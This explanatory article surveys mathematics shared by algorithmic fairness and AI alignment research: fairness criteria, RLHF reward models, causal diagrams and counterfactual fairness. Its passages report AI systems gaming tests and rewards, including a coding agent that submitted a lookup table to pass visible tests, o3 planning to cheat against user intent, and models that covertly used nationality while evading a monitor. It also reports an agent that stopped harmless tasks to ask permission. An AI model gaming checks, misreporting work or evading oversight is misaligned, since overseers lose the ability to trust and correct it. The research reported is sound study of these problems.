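# Formal tools shared by algorithmic fairness research and AI alignment research

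## What do fairness research and alignment research each try to make precise?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly. The field developed out of machine learning, law and political philosophy as lenders, courts, employers and hospitals came to rely on computed scores. Much of its work is to define "fair" as conditions that can be checked against data. AI alignment is the study of whether AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers use the word "alignment" in several competing senses, but much of the technical work starts from the practical problem that a system learns by maximising a quantity that is rarely quite what its builders wanted.

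The two fields use much of the same mathematics, including causal diagrams, counterfactuals, incentive analysis and constrained optimisation. A failure case from each field illustrates the problems this mathematics is used to study.

### Three statistical criteria for a fair score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* (2016) compared its scores with what defendants went on to do, and found that it erred about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different directions. It wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often wrongly rated white defendants as low risk. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, disputed both the analysis and the charge of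 bias.

Part of that quarrel is about data, and part is about what "biased" should mean. For the second part the field has a standard notation. Write A for the sensitive attribute (a characteristic such as race or gender on which decisions should not improperly depend), Y for what actually happens, and Ŷ for the prediction. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out three basic criteria:

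- **Independence**, Ŷ ⊥ A. Predictions follow the same distribution in every group, so their averages are equal too. For yes-or-no decisions this means that the same share of each group gets a yes, which is also called demographic parity. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, illustrate it with diabetes screening: clinics would screen the same proportion of patients in each racial group, however common the disease is in each.
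- **Separation**, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the same actual outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group. For yes-or-no predictions this means equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates, or "equalised odds".
- **Sufficiency**, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. Among people with the same score, the outcome does not depend on the group, so a given score means the same thing for everyone. Calibration by group is a close relative, which also asks that a stated probability of 70% come true 70% of the time.

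ProPublica complains that COMPAS violates separation, but a score can do that and still satisfy sufficiency. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no score can satisfy both except in special cases. Ferrara connects this result to the COMPAS controversy.

How much a flaw in the data matters also depends on the choice of criterion. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a processing error in ProPublica's dataset that raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, because each is calculated within one outcome group (those who reoffended, or those who did not) and depends little on that group's size. The share of flagged defendants who reoffend does depend on the sizes of the groups, so the error distorted it. The error therefore weakens ProPublica's evidence on separation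 less than any evidence on sufficiency from the same data.

### Reward models and reward hacking

The alignment example comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code by themselves) 30 large programming jobs. Each job came with a written specification and a set of visible tests. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features in the way a real user would. One job was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around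 the agent selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designers meant it to measure. Zhao and colleagues quantify it as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. This measure is blunt, because a large gap may reflect lack of skill as much as cheating. One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not work together, and the researchers do not regard that as deliberate. Such failures were far more common than outright exploits.

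In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define specification gaming as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under the evaluation. Five of their eight test settings involve no coding. In one, a customer-service model should send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and it games the specification if it withholds the link more often from angry customers. All the leading models they tested gamed the specification some of the time in most settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%.

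Misunderstanding does not explain all of this. An older system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no information about what human players regard as the point of the game. But *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's model o3 produced a plan to cheat on a speed test. When METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

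In these examples a program computes the score. No program can check whether an answer is helpful or tactful, so developers learn the score from people instead. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe. People compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* r to give each answer a number that accounts for those choices:

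P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores mean an even chance of preference, and a lead of one point means about 73%. In the last step the developers adjust the language model's policy π, its rule for choosing answers, so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π gives, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

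The policy that maximises this expression is π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model scores one answer a single point too high, the odds of that answer against any other rise by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the score. Lambert describes how, in such training, the true objective usually improves for a while and then gets worse as the reward keeps climbing. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Here the model does improve at the task it is trained on, but that task is getting high scores from the reward model, which is the wrong one.

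### A causal model with three variables

Error rates and reward gaps describe a system's outputs, but they don't explain why a pattern arises or what would change it. To answer those questions, both fields use structural causal models, as formulated by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model uses equations to define how each variable depends on its causes and on random inputs, which represent everything the equations leave out.

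Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, use an example small enough to work by hand. Applicants for a job take a test. Gender (A) influences which degree an applicant holds (D), the degree influences whether the applicant passes (Y), and gender has no other route to the result:

A → D → Y

Among the male applicants, 80% have a maths degree and 20% a statistics degree. Among the female applicants, 20% have a maths degree and 80% a statistics degree. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%. One set of equations that fits these rates uses two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, u and v, for each applicant. A man takes maths if u is below 0.8, and a woman if u is below 0.2. A maths graduate passes if v is below 0.51, and a statistics graduate if v is below 0.49. The pass rate is 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 50.6%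 for men and 49.4% for women.

An **intervention**, written do(D = maths), replaces the equation for the degree with a constant. Everyone now passes at 51%, and the gap of 1.2 points disappears. Intervening is different from selecting the people who already hold maths degrees. If half the applicants are women, 80% of the people selected are men. Under do(D = maths), only half of the people with maths degrees are men, because the intervention changes people's degrees but not their gender.

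A **counterfactual** is what would have happened in the same case if one variable had been different. Suppose we want to know whether a woman with a statistics degree who failed would have passed as a man. From her degree and her failure, we know that her u is at least 0.2 and her v is at least 0.49. We then set gender to male and run the equations forward with her u and v. She would have taken maths with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%. With a maths degree, she would have passed only if her v was between 0.49 and 0.51, which has probability 0.02/0.51, or about 3.9%. Her overall chance of passing as a man is therefore about 2.9%, far below the 50.6% for men in general, because her failure is evidence of a high v.

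The answer depends heavily on equations that the data cannot confirm. Suppose statistics graduates pass when v is *at least* 0.51. They still pass 49% of the time, and every observable frequency and the effect of every intervention stay the same. But now her failure implies a v below 0.51, so she would certainly have passed with a maths degree, and her chance as a man rises from 2.9% to 75%.

One counterfactual can also be nested inside another. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) consider a system that recommends posts. They ask how often a user would click on the usual posts if the user held the opinions that different posts would have produced. This nested counterfactual isolates the effect that posts have on clicks by changing the user's opinions.

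Some conclusions follow from the arrows alone, through a rule called **d-separation**, which determines which paths between two variables stay open once certain other variables are known. Knowing the middle variable of a chain (A → D → Y) or a fork (A ← D → Y) blocks the path. A collider, where two arrows meet (A → D ← Y), blocks the path unless the collider or something downstream of it is known. For example, if gender and parental income were unrelated but both affected the choice of degree, they would become related among maths graduates. If women were less likely to take maths, a woman who did would be more likely to have a parental income that favoured that choice. When the known variables block every path between two others, those two are d-separated and therefore independent given what is known, whatever the equations.

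In the hiring example, the degree d-separates gender from the result, so male and female maths graduates both pass at 51%. A score of 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates identifies the degree, so sufficiency holds exactly. Independence fails because the average score is 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women. Separation also fails because, among the applicants who pass, about 81% of the men but only 21% of the women have the higher-scoring maths degree.

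### The common form of the two problems

In both fields, an optimiser gets a measurable target that omits something people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this omission as compression. People care about many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but the training signal is a single number, so different behaviours have to share a score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same reward, and training then pushes the system towards whichever is easier to produce.

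A hospital algorithm had the same defect. It chose patients for extra care by predicting their health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that this underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had lower costs than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care. White patients and sicker Black patients got the same risk level, according to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. With a better target, the Black share of the patients selected for extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

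The cost target measured the wrong thing, whereas the accuracy target in the COMPAS case leaves something out. Overall accuracy counts mistakes without regard to who suffers them, and would do so even with perfect records of reoffending. Adding a fairness criterion to the target corrects this omission, but the criterion is itself a measurable stand-in for fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that in college admissions, several popular criteria can lead to an entering class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have had.

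The parallel is limited because the two problems can need different remedies. The hospital's target was wrong from the start, and the remedy was to replace it. A reward model may be fairly accurate for ordinary answers and become unreliable only once training has pushed the system towards unusual ones, which is why RLHF has a penalty for drift.

### Three ways to share a tool

Sometimes one theorem applies to both fairness and alignment problems. Everitt and colleagues ask how to choose an objective that leads to "safe and fair behaviour", and they apply the same results to two examples. In one, a university predicts applicants' grades, and the best predictor may depend on race. In the other, a system recommends posts, and the best policy may manipulate users' opinions.

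Fairness research can also borrow a method. Ashurst and colleagues asked when a predictor widens a gap between groups that was small in its training data. They represented the predictor in the causal diagram as a decision and its accuracy as the quantity that the decision maximises, which let them reuse existing theorems about what information an optimal decision needs. Two of the researchers, Carey and Everitt, had also worked on *Agent Incentives*.

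Researchers may also reach similar results separately. The hospital study and the work on reward hacking explain the failure of a proxy in much the same way, and both fit Goodhart's law, an older maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This similarity is evidence that the problems are related, but it does not show that ideas passed from one field to the other.

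*Transfer* is the stronger claim that one field has used a method developed in the other. It succeeds if the method produces results that the receiving field lacked and that others then use. Restating a fairness theorem in the vocabulary of alignment fails the first condition. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues could cite other work that used their diagrams, on whether people can redirect an agent and on agents that tamper with their own reward. The topics they name are all in safety.

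## How can a causal diagram show what a system is rewarded for doing?

Influence diagrams were developed to help people make hard decisions. They show what the decision-maker knows, what the decision affects and what counts as success. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues instead use the diagrams to predict how a trained system will behave. They assume that training will find the best available decision, and they work out from the diagram which facts that decision will depend on and what the system will use it to change.

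### Adding a decision and a reward to the graph

A **causal influence diagram** is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are ordinary variables, decision nodes mark what the system chooses, and utility nodes mark what it is rewarded for. An arrow from a variable into a decision node, called an *information link*, means the system observes that variable before it decides.

The paper's fairness example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees the high school and the gender, but not the race:

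race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

high school → predicted grade → accuracy

gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. A *policy* is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for making the decision from the information available to the system. It serves as the decision's structural equation, and every other node already has one. Adding a policy therefore makes the diagram an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An *optimal policy* maximizes expected total utility.

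The tests below need only the arrows. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one set of equations that fits the arrows would produce it. A negative result therefore rules out the incentive whatever the equations are, while a positive result shows only that the incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that their tests are sound, meaning they never rule out an incentive that could exist, and complete, meaning they rule out every incentive that the arrows alone can exclude.

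### Which facts would the system use?

A variable X has **value of information** if seeing it before the decision raises the best achievable result:

max E[U] when the policy can use X > max E[U] when it cannot

In the hiring example from the previous section, suppose a system must predict whether each applicant will pass the test, and half the applicants are women. With no information, it is right 50% of the time. If it sees only gender, it can predict "pass" for men and "fail" for women and be right 50.6% of the time, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. If it sees the degree, it is right 51% of the time, and also seeing gender does not improve its accuracy.

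The graphical test applies to any variable that is not downstream of the decision. The first step is to add an information link from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already. The second is to check whether the decision and all the other observations, treated as known, d-separate the variable from the utility that the decision can affect. If they do, the variable has no value of information.

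In the grade example, the high school is not separated from accuracy, because nothing on the path between them, through education and grade, is known. Gender is separated from accuracy, so it is useless to this predictor whatever equations relate the variables. One path from gender to accuracy runs directly through the predicted grade, which is known and blocks it. The other runs from the predicted grade back to the high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider between gender and high school, so knowing it connects the two, but the high school is also known and blocks this path.

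An open path does not guarantee that information has value, though. Suppose maths graduates passed 80% of the time and statistics graduates 60%. The degree would then carry information about the result, but the best guess would be "pass" for everyone, so seeing the degree would not improve the guesses. Nielsen and Jensen missed this step when they tried to prove the test complete in 1999. Everitt and colleagues fill the gap by constructing, for any graph with an open path, equations under which the information has value.

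Deleting the information links from useless observations gives what the paper calls the **minimal reduction** of the graph. In this example, that removes the link from gender but keeps the one from high school. The best achievable result stays the same, because there is always an optimal policy that ignores the deleted observations.

A variable has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy changes its decision, in at least some circumstances, when an intervention changes that variable. This can be true even if the system does not observe the variable. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to the decision. There is such a path from race, through the high school, but the only one from gender has been removed. A predictor could still treat men and women differently, but doing so would not make it more accurate. The same paper proves a theorem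 linking response incentives on sensitive attributes to counterfactual unfairness.

One repair is to hide the high school from the predictor. This removes the response incentive on race, though it may make the predictions less accurate. But it also gives race value of information, which it lacked before, because no variable known to the predictor now lies between race and the grade. The two concepts can differ because a response incentive concerns what an optimal system does with the inputs it has, whereas value of information concerns what would happen if a new input revealed race.

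Response incentives are not always bad. If a system has a shutdown button, its designers want every optimal policy to respond to it.

### What would the system try to influence?

The safety example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It works from a model of the user's original opinions:

original opinions → model of opinions → posts

original opinions → later opinions → clicks

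posts → later opinions

posts → clicks

A variable has **value of control** if letting the system set it, in addition to making its decision, would raise the best achievable utility. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to the utility. All the chance nodes here pass, including the user's opinions before seeing any posts. The system would gain from setting those opinions but has no way to do so.

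An **instrumental control incentive** requires the means too. Write X_d for the value that X would have taken under some alternative decision d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took that value while the actual decision stayed in place everywhere else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, in some situation that the system may face, every optimal policy π* satisfies

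E_π*[U_{X_d} | what the system sees] ≠ E_π*[U | what the system sees]

for some d. This is the nested counterfactual from the previous section. If the optimal posts attract ten clicks, but would attract only seven had other posts shaped the user's opinions, the gap of three clicks creates the incentive. Side effects don't count: if opinions had no influence on clicks, the posts might change them just as much, but there would be no incentive on them.

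The graphical test requires a directed path from the decision, through X, to the utility. Besides the clicks, only the later opinions lie on such a path. Everitt and colleagues suggest this might matter because emotional users may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong feelings.

Their remedy changes the reward. A separately trained model predicts how often the *original* user would click on each post, and the recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks. The user's later opinions then have no path to reward in the graph, so the recommender has no incentive to influence them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still chooses posts the user is likely to want. The remedy depends on the click predictor, because if its training data come from users whose opinions earlier posts had already moved, manipulation can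 again increase reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, suggest training it on users who each saw a single post.

### What the earlier versions got wrong

The framework has four concepts instead of two because of changes made between its two preprints. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined "observation incentives" and "intervention incentives", which are other names for value of information and value of control.

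Causal diagrams have been applied to a system that answers questions about the future. If people act on its answers, the system can earn reward through self-fulfilling prophecies, for example by predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction itself brings about. A proposed fix is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns reward if it proves correct. On tails there is still an "intervention incentive" on the state of the world, and the analyst has to notice separately that an unread answer cannot affect it.

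The 2019 definitions overstated what shapes a policy, and Carey and colleagues set out to correct this in a 2020 preprint. By those definitions, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately even if it has no way to do so, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the sensors are beyond repair. The preprint added response incentives, which count only what the system can react to, and control incentives, which count only what it can affect. It also replaced tables of probabilities with structural equations, which the new counterfactual definitions need. Under the new definitions, the question-answering system has no control incentive on the world, whichever way the coin lands.

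The 2021 paper kept the classical names for the two older concepts and renamed the control incentive the "instrumental control incentive". The research group behind this work marks both preprints as superseded on its website, Causal Incentives.

Everitt and colleagues had applied the older idea to a question of fairness in graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men were admitted at a higher rate because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagined two universities that both consider applicants' choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other secretly wants to reduce the number of women. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university may gain from inferring gender. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart because they rarely know an institution's real objective, whereas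 the builders of a machine learning system know the objective they have given it.

### A test of the objective's fairness

In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) develop a similar idea outside the original group. They consider an objective fair if it creates no incentive to infer the sensitive attribute. But the value of information depends on what else the system sees, so an attribute can appear to have no value merely because other inputs already reveal it.

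They address this by choosing a set of *essential features*, which would be legitimate grounds for the decision even if they turned out to correlate with the attribute. Then they ask whether the attribute would add value for someone who already knew those features. The essential features don't have to be observable in practice.

In their hiring example, the employer's utility is D · Q · W, where D is 1 for hiring and 0 for rejection, Q is the future quality of the applicant's work and W is the hours worked. The essential feature is Q, and the sensitive attribute S is whether the applicant will take parental leave. Leave affects hours, so even an employer who knew Q could gain from knowing S. The application form may partly reveal S through age and gender. Jørgensen and colleagues replace the utility with

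D · Q · (W − E[W | S])

which measures hours against the average for people with the same leave status. Knowing S then adds nothing to knowing Q. Because future leave does not *cause* anything on the application form, a test for causal influence on the decision would have missed the original problem.

A system can also pass under this approach even though the response-incentive test flags it. In the grade example, suppose the university treats quality of education as an essential feature. Race doesn't improve the prediction once education is known, so accuracy counts as a fair objective despite the response incentive on race. Whether that verdict is right depends on whether it is acceptable to hold poor schooling against an applicant, a moral question that the diagram makes precise but does not settle.

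### Where the tests stop

All four tests concern a single decision. This can be an ordinary prediction or the choice of a complete policy in advance, but the tests don't cover a system whose separate decisions depend on one another. They also don't measure strength. The hiring graph looks the same whether maths graduates pass two or forty percentage points more often than statistics graduates.

The arrows also have to be right. Designers know much of the graph around the decision because they chose the inputs and the reward, but arrows between race, schooling and grades are claims about society, which are harder to establish. It may also be unclear which part of a system should be a decision node. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal definition of agency for this problem. Relationships that change over time are awkward to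 draw. As Carey and colleagues warn, the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy.

The assumption of optimality is also a problem. Real systems may fall short of the optimum, and several very different policies may reach it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to study the second problem. In one example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but not about sunshine, which the reports don't record. The system could honestly report its best estimate, or it could give whatever answer the evaluators would accept as true. If the feedback is always correct during training, both policies can earn full reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about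 behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. So even a correct analysis of the reward may not show what the trained system will do in a new situation.

Results for diagrams with several decisions are still incomplete. In 2022 van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt published a complete test for value of information in "soluble" diagrams, roughly those whose decisions can be optimised one at a time in a suitable order. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) makes some progress on the remaining cases and adds *impact incentives*, which include side effects. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) combine causal models with game theory to cover several agents. They hope later work will provide a general account of incentives in such games.

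### From diagrams to trained models

Carey's thesis contains no experiments on AI systems. The closest thing to a direct trial of the theory is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for all the consequences of an action, so it can reward a harmless-looking step that sets up a cheat later. MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. Farquhar and colleagues apply the path test to both methods and find that under ordinary training an action has instrumental control incentives on all later states and rewards, and that MONA removes these incentives.

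They then trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks that included loan decisions. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

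Models trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet they scored higher than is possible without using nationality. The MONA models scored about as well as the permitted information allows. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary models' performance fell sharply, while the MONA models' performance did not change, as the diagram predicted. The results held over five training runs. The experiment tested a safety method on a discrimination problem.

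The diagram also helps to explain why nationality began to affect decisions again in one variant. In that variant, a fixed copy of the model finished the task after each rewrite, and the rewrite's approval depended on how the copy's loan decision scored. This restored a path from the rewrite, through the loan decision, to the reward.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, and it leaves the system with an incentive to impress the overseer. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems posed limited risks. They describe the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks as a special case of their method.

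*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the diagrams more loosely. Its language-model agents draw an influence diagram of their task, read it back as text, and revise it as they work. They build it with PyCID, a free Python library for analysing influence diagrams that Fox, Everitt and colleagues released in 2021. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method, compared with 31% under an existing safety prompt and 18% under a basic one. On a separate set of harmless phone tasks, the method led some agents to complete up to 14% fewer, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading messages. The software checks that a diagram has no loops or disconnected parts, but not that its arrows are correct. The benefit may come more from making the agent think about consequences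 than from the theory of incentives.

Most of the other users are also researchers, and many belong to the original group. Carey and Everitt founded the working group in late 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) had already used the diagrams to compare proposals for safe advanced AI. In fairness research, Ashurst and colleagues include two members of the group, so Jørgensen and colleagues are better evidence that the ideas have spread beyond it. The diagrams also appear in work on planning in changing environments, in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), and on economic modelling, in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). None of these works reports a lender, employer or university using the tests to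 approve or reject a system in service.

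## What does counterfactual fairness require, and how is it tied to incentives?

The response-incentive test flagged race in the grade example, but it doesn't show how the system treats any particular applicant. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition of fairness that applies to individuals. Under this definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

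### The definition and a small example

Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the other observed features and U for the background factors that the causal model leaves unexplained. A predictor Ŷ is **counterfactually fair** if, for every combination of x and a that occurs, every prediction y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

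The subscript A←a′ means that the constant a′ replaces the equation for the attribute. Both sides are conditional on the facts about the actual applicant, so the right-hand side concerns that applicant, with their own background factors, and not a typical member of the other group.

Suppose a test score follows the equation X = 50 + 10A + U, where A is 1 for a group with better schooling and 0 for everyone else. An applicant from group 0 scores 57. The calculation has three steps:

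1. **Abduction.** Infer the background from the facts. Since 57 = 50 + 0 + U, U is 7.
2. **Action.** Intervene to set A to 1 and leave U alone.
3. **Prediction.** Run the equation forward. The score becomes 50 + 10 + 7 = 67.

| | Actual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Group (A) | 0 | 1 |
| Background (U) | 7 | 7 |
| Test score (X) | 57 | 67 |
| Predictor using X | 57 | 67 |
| Predictor using X − 10A | 57 | 57 |

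The first predictor is unfair, but the second is fair because X − 10A equals 50 + U, which A does not affect. Any function of variables that A does not affect is counterfactually fair.

The fair predictor can give different predictions to applicants with equal scores. An applicant from group 1 who also scores 57 has a U of −3, and the predictor gives that applicant 47. If the causal model is right, the first applicant reached the same score despite a ten-point disadvantage.

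Removing the sensitive attribute from the inputs can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at car colour will therefore overcharge them. If it also knows their race, it can correct for this preference, and in a linear model the resulting prediction depends only on aggression.

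### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the definition on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They believed that race and sex affected both earlier grades and exam scores, so they could not safely use the grades or the scores directly.

They built two fair predictors. For the first, they assumed that a hidden variable, "knowledge", is independent of race and sex and affects all the grades and scores. This predictor estimated each student's knowledge from their record and based its prediction only on that estimate. The second predicted earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex, then used only the residuals, the part of each result that race and sex did not explain.

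The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.873 for a predictor that used all the variables, 0.894 for one that left out race and sex, 0.918 for the residual method, and 0.929 for the knowledge method. The two fair methods, residual and knowledge, therefore had errors 5% to 6% higher than the predictor that used everything. This increase needs careful interpretation because the error is measured against first-year grades, which the researchers considered biased too.

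To check the two ordinary predictors, Kusner and colleagues treated the knowledge model as the truth and simulated students' records with their actual race and sex, then with different ones. Both predictors' outputs changed with race, though the one that left out race and sex changed less. Neither changed much with sex, which had very little effect on scores in the fitted model. These results depend on the causal model being right, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experimental data on every variable could not confirm its equations.

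### Why an incentive makes every optimal policy unfair

Everitt and colleagues apply the definition to influence diagrams by replacing the prediction with the system's decision and X with what the system observes. They prove that, in a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive.

One direction of the proof assumes there is no response incentive. At least one optimal policy then makes the same decision when an intervention changes the attribute, whatever the random inputs. Its decision probabilities therefore stay the same too, so the policy is counterfactually fair.

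For the other direction, suppose that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair. The proof requires an optimal policy that never responds to the attribute, and the fair one may respond to it. For example, a college could toss a coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. Everyone has a 50% chance of admission whatever their gender, so the policy is counterfactually fair. But for any given toss, changing the applicant's gender would reverse the decision.

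The remedy is to remove the randomness. Fairness implies that the same decisions are possible in the actual and the counterfactual case. If a decision were possible in only one case, its probability would be positive on one side of the equation and zero on the other. A new policy can therefore put all decisions in a fixed order and always choose the first one that the old policy might have taken. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy randomises only between equally good decisions. It also makes the same choice in both cases, so the attribute has no response incentive.

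In the earlier hiring example, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy is enough to make every optimal policy counterfactually unfair. A system that sees each applicant's degree and gender does best by predicting "pass" for maths graduates and "fail" for statistics graduates, which is right 51% of the time. A woman with a statistics degree gets a "fail", but if she had been a man, she would have had a 75% chance of a "pass". The only counterfactually fair policies give every applicant the same chance of a "pass", and they are right 50% of the time.

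### Unfairness that is possible and unfairness that pays

A decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is an *ancestor* of the decision, meaning that a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. In the grade example, gender and race are both ancestors of the predicted grade, but only race has a response incentive. If a predictor gave women grades that were too low, training for accuracy would tend to correct the error. If the designers removed the influence of race and then retrained the predictor on the same inputs, that influence would tend to return.

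The lack of a response incentive guarantees only that *some* optimal policy is fair. If several policies are optimal, training may still find an unfair one.

The same invariance is a fault in a system with a shutdown button, because the button doesn't work if the system would have acted the same way whether or not anyone pressed it. People can use the mathematics to determine whether a decision depends on a variable, but they have to judge for themselves whether it should. An applicant's race is no reason for a worse prediction, while pressing the button is an instruction to stop. Designers therefore protect applicants by cutting the path from race to the decision, but to make a button effective, they must let the system observe it and make a press informative about which action will earn reward.

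A response incentive on the shutdown button is still not enough for safety, because an agent that blocks the shutdown is also responding to the button. Designers have to check which response the objective rewards.

### Can race be changed on its own?

A counterfactual about pressing a button has a clear meaning because anyone can press one, but it is much less clear what changing a person's race would involve.

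Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to **modularity**, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Their first example is Catholicism. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is. If a diagram shows them as effects of Catholicism, modularity implies that all Catholics could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. They compare this change to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something that is no longer water.

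They argue that sex and race work in the same way. The fact that more men than women apply to maths departments is part of what sex means as a social status, and these social meanings are what make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An arrow from sex to choice of department treats sex as something that would stay the same without such patterns. They suggest drawing diagrams of what makes up a social group and basing the argument about fairness on these diagrams.

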